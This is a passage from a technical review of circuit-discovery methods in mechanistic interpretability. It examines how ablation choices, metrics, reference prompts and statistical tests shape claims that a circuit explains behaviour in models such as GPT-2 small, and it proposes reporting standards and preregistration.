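*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* gives a geometric proof that this happens even when the values come from real prompts. Suppose a layer has two activations, and natural inputs produce only points within a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. The points $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are on its edge. If we take the first coordinate from the first point and the second from the other, we get $(1, 1)$, which is outside the circle because it is $\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. The proof extends to almost every shape other than a box whose sides line up with the coordinates, so a researcher who makes enough swaps will leave the natural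 range.

Leaving that range does no harm if the change doesn't affect later layers. For example, if a layer multiplies its input $h$ by a matrix $W$, and $Wv = 0$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$, so adding $v$ has no effect on the layer's output. The change is harmful if it activates a pathway that natural inputs don't activate. The model may then give the answer the researcher expected, but for the wrong reason, as in the earlier example with the unused route. The change may also affect behaviour that the experiment doesn't test.

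Whether the change matters depends on the claim. Adding $v$ doesn't affect a claim about the layer's total output, but it could mislead someone studying what each weight contributes. Similarly, zeroing a head creates an unnatural activation but still shows what happens when the head is off. The resulting loss is an artefact only if the researcher presents it as a measure of how much the head's information about the prompt matters.

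*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proposes a partial remedy for learned interventions, such as those that first find a rotation of the activations. An extra term in the training objective pulls the altered activations towards natural ones. In a seven-billion-parameter model, this reduced the divergence without lowering the intervention's accuracy. The remedy doesn't help with ordinary mean ablation, which involves no training.

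### Interactions between components

Results that depend on the state of the rest of the model can look like noise, even when the experiment contains no randomness. Suppose a model multiplies components $M$ and $B$, both of which are 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one. Setting $M$ to 1 in the clean run lowers the output from 9 to 3, a drop of 6. Restoring $M$ to 3 in the corrupted run raises the output from 1 to 3, a gain of 2. The difference between the drop and the gain, 4, is the interaction term. If both corrupted values were 2.9 instead of 1, the drop would be 0.30 and the gain 0.29, leaving an interaction of 0.01.

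For a smooth model, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction equals

$$\delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B,$$

where $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses the component, and $\bar{H}$ measures how sharply the later computation curves between them. If the prompts are close together, both changes are small and their product is smaller still. This fits the results for GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ in one word and the two ways of ranking heads had a correlation of 0.996. On the year task in GPT-2 XL, the correlation was only 0.10.

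Interactions are much rarer in models compiled from programs. Of 129 such models, 99 had essentially no interaction for any component and pair of inputs. X-Proportion is a clean example of ablation methods answering different causal questions, but interactions are so rare in compiled models that they are a poor guide to how often ablation results will conflict in trained ones.

Ablating other components can reverse the sign of a component's effect. One backup name mover in GPT-2 small has an effect of −0.36 on the logit difference in the intact model, so it works against the right answer. Ablating the main name movers changes its effect to +0.24. Both numbers are correct, and averaging them would hide how the effect depends on the other components. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting interactions as a warning that a component's importance depends on its context.

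### How much does each choice contribute?

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, compared several sources of disagreement in one experiment. He ran circuit discovery on IOI in GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of settings, of which 7,561 gave a usable circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about the size of the circuit and which layers it mainly uses. Two statements disagreed in 73.2% of pairs. Mahale then calculated how often they would disagree if everyone used the same value for one setting:

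| Setting held fixed | Pairs that still disagree |
|---|---|
| Sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Source of the corrupted prompts | 70.9% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |

Fixing the sample of prompts barely reduced the disagreement, which is strong evidence against sampling noise as the main cause here. Fixing the ablation method helped only a little more. But the ablation method had a much larger effect on circuit size. Its interaction with the source of the corrupted prompts accounted for 78.8% of the variance in the logarithm of circuit size, while the metric accounted for 0.7%. How much the ablation method matters therefore depends on which feature of the circuits a researcher compares.

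Some of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and a circuit of 10 edges can have an overlap of at most 0.002 with one of 5,000, so the median overlap of 4% is weaker evidence of disagreement than it seems. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and dropped size from the statements, 27% of pairs still disagreed about which layers mattered most. These percentages depend partly on the mix of metrics, since 52% of the usable circuits came from one metric.

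Unlike the Pythia circuits, these circuits didn't behave alike. Their functional agreement was 0.015, barely above chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The two results may be compatible, because Makou and colleagues changed only the words in the prompts, whereas Mahale also changed the search, the ablation and the metric. Changing the prompts may mostly swap interchangeable edges, while changing the method can select a circuit that does something else. The studies used different models and tasks, so testing this would require varying both the prompts and the method on the same task.

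## What can a study claim when it says a circuit explains a behaviour, and what must it report?

The claim that "twenty-six attention heads explain how GPT-2 small picks the right name" can't be true or false until the study specifies the inputs, the ablation and its reference distribution, the metric, and whether it tested sufficiency or necessity. Depending on the test, those heads recover 87% of the model's preference for the right name, more than 100%, or less than 0%.

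### The complete form of a circuit claim

Let $T$ be the distribution of task prompts, $m$ the metric, and $\tilde{a}$ the replacement values, which come from a reference distribution $D$ by a stated rule such as taking the mean. The claim that circuit $C$ is sufficient then has the form

$$\Big|\, \mathbb{E}_{X \sim T}\big[m(M_{\bar{C}}(X, \tilde{a}))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim T}\big[m(M(X))\big] \Big| \le \delta,$$

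where $\bar{C}$ is the complement and $\delta$ is the largest difference that the researchers will accept as a match. The claim that $C$ is necessary is about ablating the circuit itself:

$$\mathbb{E}_{X \sim T}\big[m(M(X))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim T}\big[m(M_{C}(X, \tilde{a}))\big] \ge \delta'.$$

Here $\delta'$ is the smallest drop that counts as losing the behaviour.

In this form, the IOI claim is about sufficiency. It is roughly that if every head outside the circuit outputs its average over ABC prompts from the same template, and all MLP blocks run as usual, GPT-2 small still separates the two names by 3.10 logits on average on prompts from 15 sentence templates. The normal separation is 3.56.

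The long version is a much weaker claim than the short one. It depends on whatever the ABC averages and the MLP blocks still supply, and it describes only the average prompt. It would also remain true if other heads could do the same job.

A reader can accept every number in a circuit study and still doubt that the intact model works the way the study describes. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers need further assumptions to infer a mechanism from a good score. For the IOI circuit they list three: the circuit contains every route by which the model solves the task, the ablation doesn't activate parallel routes, and the logit difference captures the behaviour. The second assumption fails when researchers ablate the main name movers, because this activates the backup name movers.

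Lin and Liu want papers to number such assumptions, test or stress at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if that assumption failed. None of the ten papers they audited had a section that did this. They also found none in a second audit of 30 papers, but the coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, where no such section would appear.

### Why overlap with a "ground truth" circuit misleads

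Researchers who build automated circuit searches have often graded them by how many edges of a published circuit they recover. Miller and colleagues warn that this score can mislead if the published circuit was found using a different ablation method from the search.

Suppose a published circuit contains ten edges that matter under zero ablation, but two of them carry only values that never change between prompts. The correct circuit under resample ablation then has only the other eight. A perfect search that uses resampling returns those eight and recovers 80% of the published circuit. A worse search could miss two of the eight, include the two constant edges by accident, and also recover 80%. Tuning a search to raise this score would push it towards edges that don't matter under resampling. This mismatch occurs in the compiled model X-Proportion.

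A search can also differ from the published circuit in what it ablates. Two of the methods that Conmy and colleagues tested scored whole nodes, and they turned the scores into a circuit by keeping every edge between two important nodes. As Miller and colleagues point out, two nodes can be important even when the edge between them isn't, so these methods may have been unable to rank the edges correctly.

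Some published circuits also contain edges they don't need. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) removed edges one at a time, starting with the least important. They could remove about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit, and about half of those in the circuit for predicting a later year, without making the circuits less faithful. A search that correctly omitted those edges would score worse when compared with the published circuit.

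Overlap can depend more on the search method than on the task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani ran two search methods on the same models and tasks. The two methods' circuits for the same task had a Jaccard overlap of 0.23, while one method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. If a study treated one method's circuit as the correct one, a circuit for the wrong task could therefore score higher than another method's circuit for the right task.

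An overlap score between two circuits is informative when both were found using the same ablation, reference distribution and level of detail. Otherwise, it is safer to run the same test on both circuits and compare the results.

### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Even a complete claim doesn't show whether 87% is a good score, because it doesn't show how well other circuits would score. Shi and colleagues turned three ideals into statistical tests and applied the tests to six circuits. Two are in compiled models, and four are in trained models: the IOI circuit, the later-year circuit, the Python documentation circuit, and an induction circuit, which continues repeated text.

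| Test | What a circuit needs to pass | Circuits in trained models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | It scores higher than the full model on 40–60% of prompts | None |
| Independence | With the circuit ablated, the score on a prompt is unrelated to the intact model's score | Induction |
| Minimality | Every edge matters more than at least 90% of spare edges | Induction, and possibly documentation |

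Both compiled circuits passed all three tests. To measure how much removing a spare edge changes the score, Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit and removed one of the new edges, repeating this 1,000 to 10,000 times. They report in the main text that the documentation circuit is minimal, but in an appendix they report that fewer than half of its edges have a distinguishably larger effect on the score than the spare ones.

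The IOI circuit came closest to passing the equivalence test, scoring higher than the model on 24% of prompts. The other three circuits did so on 3–10%. But the test doesn't measure the size of the differences. A circuit that scored 0.01 lower than the model on every prompt would fail, while one that scored 3 higher on half the prompts and 3 lower on the rest would pass.

For the independence test, the researchers shuffled the intact model's scores among the prompts to see how much dependence chance alone would produce. A circuit passes if they find no more dependence than that, so a test with little data is easier to pass. They didn't measure how often their tests would miss a real failure, and the induction data contain only 40 text sequences.

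They also ran a less demanding test, comparing the circuits with random ones. The IOI and later-year circuits were reliably more faithful than random circuits 90% the size of the full model. This is good evidence that people hadn't found these circuits by luck, even if some random circuits did badly only because they lacked one edge that the task needs.

The necessity results depended on the ablation method. When the ablation used activations from matched prompts, ablating either the IOI circuit or the later-year circuit moved the model further from its normal behaviour than ablating the entire model did. With zero ablation, neither circuit had this effect.

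This has a plausible explanation. If every activation comes from a sentence about three unrelated people, the model behaves as it would on that sentence and should not favour either of the original names. If only the circuit's activations come from that sentence, the rest of the model still processes the original one, and some of it favours the wrong name. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the same order when they ablated all of GPT-2 small's heads. So whether a statement such as "nothing does more damage than removing this circuit" is true can depend on the replacement used.

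### How badly can a circuit fail on a single prompt?

Average scores can hide prompts on which a circuit fails completely. To look for such prompts, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*) measured the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the model's on a million pairs of prompts for each of three tasks. One prompt in each pair was the input, and the other supplied the activations for every edge outside the circuit. They made the comparison first with the second prompt drawn at random and then with a matched one.

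| Circuit | Mean, random | Maximum, random | Mean, matched | 99th percentile, matched | Maximum, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Matching the prompts reduces the IOI average by a factor of almost nine, and the documentation circuit then looks worst instead of IOI. Even with matched prompts, the worst IOI case is about 15 times the average.

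The circuit fails on ordinary sentences. In one, Jacob gives Stephen a necklace. The model correctly predicted "Stephen", but the circuit predicted "Jacob" with great confidence. Among the random pairs, the circuit did especially badly on sentences about a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the worst pair was about a basketball, and the data contain only eight objects.

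Some of the failures may come from the replacement activations instead. In three of the five worst matched cases, the supposedly unrelated sentence contained the name that the circuit wrongly predicted. For example, the prompt about Stephen and Jacob was paired with one about Jacob and Kelly. The ablated edges therefore carried information about one of the original names, which an ABC prompt should exclude.

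The later-year circuit's worst random pairs combined a late year such as 1694, which leaves few valid answers, with a year ending in 01, which leaves almost all of them. Even in the ten worst pairs, the circuit's top answer matched the model's.

A small sample of prompts can put an upper limit on a percentile of the loss, though no sample can show how bad the worst possible prompt is. The chance that $n$ independent prompts all have losses below the 95th percentile is $0.95^n$. With 59 prompts this is just under 5%, so we can be 95% confident that the largest loss in the sample is at or above the 95th percentile. For the 99th percentile, we need 299 prompts. The largest loss may be far above the percentile it limits. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso show that with about 1,050 prompts, a researcher can instead use the sample's 99.5th percentile as the upper limit on the true 99th percentile,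 which is usually much tighter.

### Circuits that every task needs

A circuit can be necessary for a task and still reveal little about it, because unrelated tasks may need the same components. Li and Subramani tested for this in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, each with two to four billion parameters. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions.

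They scored every component on each of 1,000 prompts per task. The task's circuit consisted of the components that made the top 10% on at least half of the prompts. They did this once for attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and once for the individual neurons inside MLP blocks. They used two scoring methods. EAP-IG averages gradients between the corrupted and the clean prompt, while RelP uses modified rules to pass importance backwards through the network.

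On 200 further prompts per task, they set each circuit's activations to zero and measured the drop in accuracy. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop on task $A$ from ablating task $B$'s circuit, the specificity gap for $A$ is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5} \sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B.$$

A gap near zero means ablating a task's own circuit harms performance on that task about as much as ablating another task's circuit. The table also shows reuse, the share of a single prompt's circuit that the task's circuit covers. The last column comes from an appendix that repeats the tests with mean ablation.

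| Circuits made of | Scoring method | Median reuse | Gap in points, zero ablation | Gap in points, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks are consistent across prompts but hardly specific to their task. The neuron circuits are much more task-specific, but few of their neurons recur across prompts. A study that reports "the addition circuit" could therefore be describing components that most tasks require, or neurons that matter for only some addition prompts.

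In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. Li and Subramani also separated the components that two circuits shared from those that only one contained. Ablating the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. The components exclusive to addition seemed specialised, since ablating them removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

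The 0.7-point gap is less surprising given what the circuits contained. In all five models, the average single-prompt circuit from EAP-IG included more than 60% of the MLP blocks. In Gemma 2 2B, the addition circuit consisted of about 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks and no attention heads, and ablating that many blocks would probably ruin performance on any task.

The necessity test compares each circuit with a random set of the same number of heads and MLP blocks from outside the circuit. With 24 of the 26 MLP blocks in the circuit, only two remain for the comparison, so some of the measured necessity may reflect a general difference between MLP blocks and heads.

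### What agreement between two ablations adds

Li and Subramani repeated the experiment with mean ablation, averaging activations over the corrupted prompts of the task they were testing. They compared the accuracy drops under the two ablations across 180 combinations of model, tested task and ablated circuit. For heads and MLP blocks, the drops correlated at 0.97 whether the scoring method was EAP-IG or RelP. For neurons, the correlations were 0.86 with EAP-IG and 0.80 with RelP, and they rose to between 0.91 and 0.98 when a neuron had to recur in at least 75% of prompts to count.

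A high correlation doesn't show that the drops were equally large, because it would have been perfect even if mean ablation had done exactly half as much damage as zero ablation everywhere. The average necessity scores are better evidence that the drops were similar. On a scale where 1 is the model's full accuracy, they were 0.56 under zero ablation and 0.59 under mean ablation for the EAP-IG circuits of heads and MLP blocks, and 0.49 under both for the EAP-IG neuron circuits.

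Zeroing an MLP block also removes any constant contribution that later layers rely on for every task, but the agreement rules this out as the main cause of the low specificity. Mean ablation preserves such constants, so it should have produced a much larger gap if losing them had caused most of the damage to other tasks, but the gap rose by less than one point.

But two ablation methods can give the same result because they share a flaw. Zero and mean ablation both replace a component's output with a constant, which removes everything the component conveys about the current prompt. Suppose an MLP block outputs two numbers, one used only for addition and the other only for IOI. Either ablation would break both tasks, so both would indicate that the block isn't specific to one task. A counterfactual swap that changed only the sum would affect addition and leave IOI intact. Li and Subramani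 mention matched-prompt replacement as an alternative, but their check used only mean ablation.

Both ablations also tested the same circuits, so neither could reveal a mistake in the search for those circuits. A similar mistake may have occurred with IOI in Gemma 2 2B, where the researchers also built circuits from "features", patterns that a separate network learns to extract from the activations. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each prompt's own top-scoring features instead made the right name at least 160,000 times less probable.

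Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between prompts. The rule that a feature must recur in half the prompts had therefore excluded the features that select the name. Changing the replacement value for the recurring features would not have revealed this.

A second ablation is most useful when it differs from the first in a way that could overturn the claim. For a claim about specificity, the second ablation would swap activations between matched prompts.

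### What each position requires

Someone who thinks that different ablations answer different questions should first state their question without mentioning the replacement, then derive the ablation from it. For example, if the question is which heads choose between the two names, given that a name comes next, the replacement should keep the information that a name comes next and remove the information about which name is right. They should also say which result would count against the circuit.

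Someone who accepts Li and Janson's account should report the optimal gap alongside the usual one. They need to state the loss, the prompts they used to fit the constants, and whether the constants could vary by token position. Researchers who can't run a full search can still run a short one, because any constant gives an upper limit on the minimum gap. If mean ablation gives a gap of 0.04 and a briefly fitted constant gives 0.01, at least three quarters of the mean-ablation gap was avoidable.

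Optimal ablation is the most cautious total ablation for supporting a claim of necessity, but the gate example showed that it is lenient for supporting a claim of sufficiency. A claim of sufficiency therefore also needs a stricter test.

### A list and a specimen

Miller and colleagues ask for a precise description of the procedure and for worst-case as well as average results. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to rerun the search on resampled data as a matter of routine and to report how stable the circuit is. Together with the results above, this suggests that a study should report:

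- the question, and whether the claim is about sufficiency, necessity or both
- the model, the prompts and the exact circuit, including everything outside it that kept running
- what the researchers replaced (nodes, edges or paths), with which values, and how many reference prompts those came from
- the metric and the order of averaging, with scores for the intact and the fully ablated model
- the spread across prompts, a high percentile of the loss, and stability under resampling
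- scores for random circuits, and the effect of ablating the circuit on other tasks
- results under a second ablation that could overturn the claim, and the optimal gap where it is affordable
- which of these choices the researchers made before they saw any results

Lin and Liu acknowledge that disclosure sections can turn into boilerplate. Specific numbers make that harder, as in this specimen for the IOI circuit:

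| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Given that a name comes next, which heads are enough for GPT-2 small to prefer the indirect object to the repeated name? |
| Type of claim | Sufficiency |
| Prompts | 15 templates with random names, in both orders |
| Circuit | 26 heads at specified token positions, with all MLP blocks running |
| Ablation | Node ablation of all other heads and positions, with means for each template and position |
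| Reference distribution | ABC prompts, around seven per template |
| Metric | Circuit's average logit difference divided by the full model's |
| Result | 3.10 / 3.56 = 87% |
| Spread | Interquartile range of up to 50% |
| Other ablations | Median above 100% with edge ablation and means; lower with single ABC prompts than with means |
| Worst cases | With edges and matched prompts, a KL divergence of 2.49 at the 99th percentile and 8.83 at most |
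| Random circuits | With edges and matched prompts, more faithful than random circuits of 90% of the model's size |
| Outside the claim | Why the model expects a name, whether other heads could do the same job, and sentences of other kinds |

Wang and colleagues made the claim and reported its main result. Miller and colleagues measured the spread and tried the other ablations, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found the worst cases, and Shi and colleagues ran the comparison with random circuits.

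The figure of around seven reference prompts per template comes from Miller and colleagues' description of the original test. A study should report the exact number, because the score rises with it. The specimen omits which choices the original researchers made before seeing the results, because only they could supply that information.

### Choosing the ablation afterwards

If the question determines the ablation, a researcher who gets a poor score can change the question to justify a different ablation. Someone whose IOI circuit scores poorly when activations are replaced with those from single ABC prompts could switch to mean activations and say they only wanted to remove information, not insert a rival answer. Both questions are legitimate, so a reader of the paper would see nothing wrong.

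Trying several ablations raises the chance of a false success, even if none of them is lenient. If a worthless circuit had a 10% chance of passing under each of seven ablations, and the results were independent, it would pass at least one of them 52% of the time. Real ablations give correlated results, which lowers this figure, but researchers can also vary the metric and the prompts, which raises it. In Mahale's experiment, 47.9% of the usable settings produced a circuit mainly in early layers and 43.6% a circuit mainly in late layers. He had taken every setting from a published implementation, so a researcher could have defended either conclusion. Shi and colleagues warn that their hypothesis tests could be misused in the same way.

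The usual remedy is to fix the choices in advance. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes a template in which researchers commit to the model version, settings and exact prompts, disclose their pilot tests, and separate confirmatory from exploratory analyses. A circuit study could likewise commit to its ablation, reference prompts, metric and passing score. Mahale shows that this is practical by publishing his plan before the main run, drafting an abstract for each possible outcome, and keeping a dated log of every deviation.

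Preregistration is less effective when the researcher already knows which ablation is lenient. Anyone who has read the IOI literature can predict that mean ablation will give a higher score than substituting activations from single ABC prompts, and can preregister mean ablation. A plan should therefore explain why the ablation suits the research question. Exploring on one set of prompts and confirming on another isn't enough by itself, because the lenient ablation would still be lenient on the new prompts.

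A plan also doesn't guarantee a good measure. Mahale registered a comparison between the circuits his searches found and random ones, across all sizes. Statements based on the searched circuits disagreed more often than those based on random circuits (73% against 68% of pairs). In the fairer comparison, among circuits of equal size, they disagreed less often (27% against 42%). He reported both results and explained why the registered one was misleading, which is better than following a flawed plan without comment or dropping it.

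Researchers can also report how many defensible settings support their claim. Mahale would accept a claim at tolerance $\alpha$ only if the most common statement accounts for at least $1 - \alpha$ of the settings. For IOI, the most common statement accounted for 41.1%, while his loosest standard requires 80%. But his count pools ablations that answer different questions, so part of the shortfall may not reflect disagreement. A fairer count would include only the settings that fit the stated question. If the question is how the model chooses between two names, the count would include means and matched activations from ABC prompts but exclude zero ablation.
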